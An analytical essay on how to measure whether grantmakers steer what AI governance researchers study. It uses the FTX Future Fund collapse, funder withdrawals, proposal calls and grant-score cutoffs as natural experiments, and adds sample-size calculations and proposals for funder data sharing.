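To estimate how much funders change what AI governance researchers study, an analyst needs funding that varied for reasons unrelated to what the researchers wanted to study. Three past events are worth trying: the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's first call for AI governance proposals. An analyst could also compare applicants whom a funder narrowly accepted with those it narrowly declined.

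### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund began in February 2022. The analyst who later tallied the field's 2024 funding estimated that the fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. Its team resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), the team regretted that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

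Grantees lost this money because a cryptocurrency exchange failed, which had nothing to do with their research. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, on November 30, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two events. The invented figures below show the problem. They give the share of each group's papers that concern catastrophic risk.

| | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | Change |
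|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees who lost money | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Grantees who kept money | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

Researchers who lost a grant moved 5 points towards catastrophic risk (first row), while those who kept their money moved 15 points, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 5 − 15 = −10 points. This removes ChatGPT's influence as long as ChatGPT would have moved both groups equally. Without the comparison, the 5-point rise could be mistaken for evidence that losing a grant made people slightly more interested in the subject.

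That assumption is more plausible if the analyst compares Future Fund grantees with one another, because the same fund chose them all within a few months. The analyst could also compare people who received their grants in July 2022 with people who received them in September, because the bankruptcy forced many recipients to return money that had arrived after about August 11. Nobody knew at the time that the date would matter. But some July recipients may also have feared a demand for repayment and left the money unspent, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

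The analyst would need payment dates, which are harder to find than the archived list of awards. Four days after the resignations, Fortune (2022) reported that the status of all the fund's grants was unclear. It also reported a $15 million grant to Longview, which passes money on to others. Researchers who were counting on money from Longview may have lost it without appearing on the Future Fund's list, so the analyst could mistakenly put them in the comparison group.

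The biggest problem is that grantees could get replacement money from Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had similar priorities. If most of them found new money within months, they would have kept working on catastrophic risk, and the comparison would show little steering even if funding was what kept them there. It would be better to keep everyone in the analysis and record each person's net loss of funding than to drop those who found replacements, because funders probably replaced the funding of the people whose work they liked most.

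The clearest evidence for steering would be if researchers who lost funding returned to their earlier subjects, such as discrimination, more often than those who kept it. If they continued studying catastrophic risk on a university salary or their savings, that would count against steering. If they left research, funding had determined who could stay in the field, which is selection. Even a clear result would only measure the effect of losing funding. A researcher who switched subjects for a grant might stay with the new subject after the grant ended, having already learned it.

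### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding some areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including the welfare of farmed invertebrates and wild animals. This may also have reduced funding for research on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences), but the evidence for that is weaker. Good Ventures' limits on funding right-of-centre advocacy affect who works on AI policy, but they don't exclude a research topic. There is no clear evidence that Good Ventures stopped funding any of the main topics in AI governance research.

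The amount of money withdrawn is also hard to establish. Grant records list the grants a funder makes, so a withdrawal appears only as missing renewals. An analyst would have to use each recipient's earlier grants to estimate its loss.

Digital sentience is the most relevant of these subjects, because some of its researchers ask what legal protection AI systems should have. The analyst could compare researchers who lost Good Ventures funding with others who studied the same question on university salaries, and see whether the first group published less on it after 2024. It would be good evidence of steering if they moved to subjects that Good Ventures still funded, such as catastrophic risk, and evidence against steering, at least for them, if they stayed with digital sentience.

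Few people study the subject, though, and those who lost money could apply to other funders. Manifund reports that Longview has run a private fund for digital minds, and that Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its main interests. In animal welfare, another foundation also agreed to support the insect work of the research organization Rethink Priorities through 2026. The withdrawal is therefore a weak test of the critics' charge, although it could show whether Good Ventures' grantees in a neighbouring field will change research topics to get funding.

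### Papers on the subjects in a call

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals in AI governance ran from 2024 until January 25, 2026, and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. An analyst could count papers on the subjects the request named and on other governance subjects, before and after it opened.

The six subject areas are too broad for this comparison, because almost any governance paper could count as "law" or "policy development". The funder's longer list of specific research questions would work better. The comparison group would be governance papers on questions missing from that list, including questions about present harms. The analyst should define both groups before counting any papers, since moving a few borderline subjects could easily change the result.

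Suppose papers on the questions listed in the call rise from 100 to 180 a year, while papers on other questions rise by 40%, from 300 to 420. If papers on the listed questions had also grown by 40%, they would have reached 140 a year, so the call appears to have added 40 papers a year.

But the funder may have listed those questions because they were already becoming more important. An analyst can check this by comparing growth rates in the years before the call. If papers on the listed questions were already growing twice as fast in 2022 and 2023, the call probably made little difference. A gap that appears only after 2024 is better evidence of funder influence, although outside events could still explain it. For example, the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and probably increased interest in some of the same legal questions.

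The end of the call provides a second test, because Coefficient Giving closed it partly to free up staff time, which has little to do with how interesting the questions are. If the prospect of a grant was attracting researchers, those without grants should gradually lose interest in the listed questions after the call closed. However, Project Tailwind and other programmes still offer money for similar work, so the drop could be small even if steering was common.

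Counting papers by subject helps by including rejected applicants, who changed direction about as much as successful ones in Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study. But the counts alone can't show who wrote the extra 40 papers. If researchers who used to study unlisted questions wrote most of them, and their old subjects lost papers, that would support the critics. If newcomers or people already working on the listed questions wrote them, the call may have expanded research on catastrophic risk without drawing anyone away from present harms. It is also too early for a firm answer, because a project that won a grant in 2025 may not produce a paper until 2027.

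### Applicants near a cutoff

Suppose a funder scores every application from 0 to 100 and funds those with at least 70. Applicants who score 95 and 40 probably differ in many ways, but applicants who score 71 and 69 may differ only in which reviewer they got. A *regression discontinuity* design uses this. The analyst plots a later outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two lines at 70:

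jump = outcome just above the cutoff − outcome just below the cutoff

Suppose 66% of applicants just above the cutoff are studying catastrophic risk two years later, compared with 56% of those just below it, a difference of 10 percentage points. Some declined applicants will have found money elsewhere, so the analyst also has to measure how much the cutoff changed funding. If 90% of applicants just above it and 40% of those just below it had funding, the cutoff raised the share with funding by 50 percentage points. The estimated effect of funding is then 10 / 0.5 = 20 percentage points.

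The method fails if reviewers know the cutoff is 70 and raise a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 71. An unusual number of scores just above 70 would be a warning sign. The estimate also applies only to applicants near the cutoff, who may respond to funding differently from a researcher whom every funder wants to support.

Some funders have used suitable scores. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* describes a programme that received 722 applications and ranked those that passed its early stages by a single weighted score. But the programme was for the effective altruism movement in general, so it probably had few applicants in AI governance.

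The Survival and Flourishing Fund has more relevant applicants, but its process doesn't produce a single score. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the fund's outside evaluators in 2026 explained that evaluators draw a curve for each applicant, showing the value of giving it different amounts of money. Software then uses the curves to calculate grants. One evaluator initially assigned no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, then changed some of the curves after a colleague disagreed. The donor also decides how much to rely on each evaluator. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the donor could also adjust the final amounts in that round.

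An analyst could still construct a score from the "synthetic mean Recommender", the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average of all its evaluators' curves. The analyst could rank applicants by the value this average assigns to their first $10,000 and look for a point below which few received grants. The fund's published results for 2025 split each organization's total among the three groups of evaluators and the synthetic mean. But totals for successful applicants don't show how close the others came to receiving grants, so the analyst would need the curves themselves.

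In the 2026 round, the donors settled the budget only at the end, recommending $63.1 million after an estimate of $14–28 million. This makes manipulation less likely, because evaluators would have found it hard to push a favourite just over a cutoff that nobody could predict.

Other features make the round harder to use. The fund required each evaluator to form an opinion on only 50 of about 200 proposals, so many curves may be missing or carelessly drawn. Most applicants also had some of the fund's money already. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that guarantees entry to the main round. The fund approved over $8 million of these grants in April and May 2026. If all of that money went to the roughly 200 proposals in the main round, each got about $40,000 on average, compared with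 about $549,000 for each of the 115 grants recommended later. The design would therefore compare applicants who got a lot of money with applicants who got a little.

The 2026 round also seems to offer a simpler comparison. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, declined to carry forward some applications that evaluators had recommended. These applicants look like a natural comparison group for successful applicants because they impressed the evaluators but did not get the recommended money.

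However, the company did not choose which applications to block at random. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company is most likely to object when it thinks a grant's risks outweigh its benefits. It asked an outside panel for non-binding opinions on 30–35 proposed grants. The company also does not want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, so the blocked applications may have included more campaigning and less research than the others. An analyst could limit the comparison to proposals that divided the panel, but there would be very few.

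If grants steer researchers, applicants who scored just below a funder's cutoff should leave catastrophic risk for other subjects more often than those just above it. If both groups stay with the subject equally often, the grant itself probably didn't keep them there. They might still have chosen the subject in order to apply, so the analyst should also check what they studied before they heard about the funding. Several years of earlier papers on catastrophic risk would suggest that the funder selected people who were already interested in it.

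### How many researchers would be enough?

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a real effect if it includes too few people. Suppose funding raises the share of researchers who study catastrophic risk from 50% to 70%. The number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.5, and p is their average, 0.6. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real one. The result is 93 researchers in each group, and smaller effects require far more.

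| Share with funding | Share without funding | Researchers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20 |
| 70% | 50% | 93 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,565 |

The comparison requires more researchers if some of those who lose or miss a grant find other funding. If half of them find equivalent funding, 60% of everyone who lost or missed a grant will study catastrophic risk instead of 50%. The analyst then has to distinguish 70% from 60%, which takes 356 researchers in each group. A regression discontinuity design usually needs several times as many people as a randomized experiment because only those near the cutoff are very informative.

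Manifund's counts for 2025 include 189 grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, 88 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and 20 from the Long-Term Future Fund. If a quarter of these 297 grants supported governance research, which is only a guess, that would be about 74 grants. Even counting one researcher per grant, a year of grants from all three funders would not fill one group of 93.

Grants to think tanks cover more people, but colleagues' topic choices aren't independent, since one director's decision can change them all. A standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of researchers at each organization and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With five researchers per organization and a correlation of 0.5, the required sample triples to 279 researchers in each group, from about 56 organizations.

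A large number of declined applicants would help, but even with an unlimited comparison group, the analyst would still need about 47 funded researchers to distinguish 70% from 50%. Data on what people studied earlier could also reduce the sample needed. If the outcome is the share of each person's papers on catastrophic risk, and the earlier and later shares correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier share cuts the required sample roughly in half.

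With these adjustments, several years of Coefficient Giving's governance applications could probably support a useful study. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel reviewed too few applications for one. Even if the company blocked half of the 35, neither group would reach the 20 people needed to distinguish 90% from 50%. The FTX collapse has a similar limit, because the number of governance researchers it affected is fixed.

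### Data that funders could release

Funders already hold most of the missing evidence. The most useful items would be:

- **Declined applications**, including dates and the amounts requested. Without these, the analyst has no comparison group.
- **Scores or value curves**, along with the rule that turned them into decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund should have detailed records, because its software logs every edit that evaluators make.
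- **Who proposed each project**, and when the funder and applicant first discussed it. This would help identify people who had chosen their subject before money was available.
- **Topic codes** for every application, using the same definitions for funded and declined work. The codes should describe the applicant's earlier research as well as the proposal.

Applicants have good reasons to object to publication. A public rejection could hurt someone's chances of getting a job, and applications can contain salaries, references and unpublished ideas. Evaluators may also be less frank if they expect applicants to read their comments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promises applicants that it will not share their materials or its evaluations without permission, except with its evaluators, its affiliates and other potential funders. Removing names isn't enough in such a small field, because colleagues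 might recognize a person from a one-sentence description of the project.

A trusted third party, such as a university's secure data centre, could address most of these objections. Funders would send it the named applications, and its staff would match them to later publications. Coders who did not know which applicants had won grants would assign the topics. Outside analysts would publish their plan in advance, submit their calculations to the centre, and receive only totals for groups of, say, ten or more people. The centre should not depend on any funder for its budget, and the funders should agree beforehand that it can publish the results, whatever they are.

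Funders should ask applicants for permission to share their information with researchers when they apply, before anyone knows the outcome. If a funder asks after announcing its decisions, declined applicants who have since done well may be the most willing to agree. The comparison group would then contain too many people who stayed in the field, and the study would underestimate the effect of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already asks applicants on its form about their preferences for sharing information, so adding a question about research would be easy.

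Some newer funding schemes share much more. Lightcone Commons shows potential funders all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money, although this access doesn't include permission to use them in a study. Grantmaking.ai published most of the content of the applications to its first round, which closed in July 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and it funded 33. If all 33 were among those endorsed, another 58 had a reviewer's support but no grant. An analyst could start following both groups now. But the grants averaged only about $30,000, every project had to concern existential risk from AI, and with groups this small, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of nearly 30 percentage points or more.
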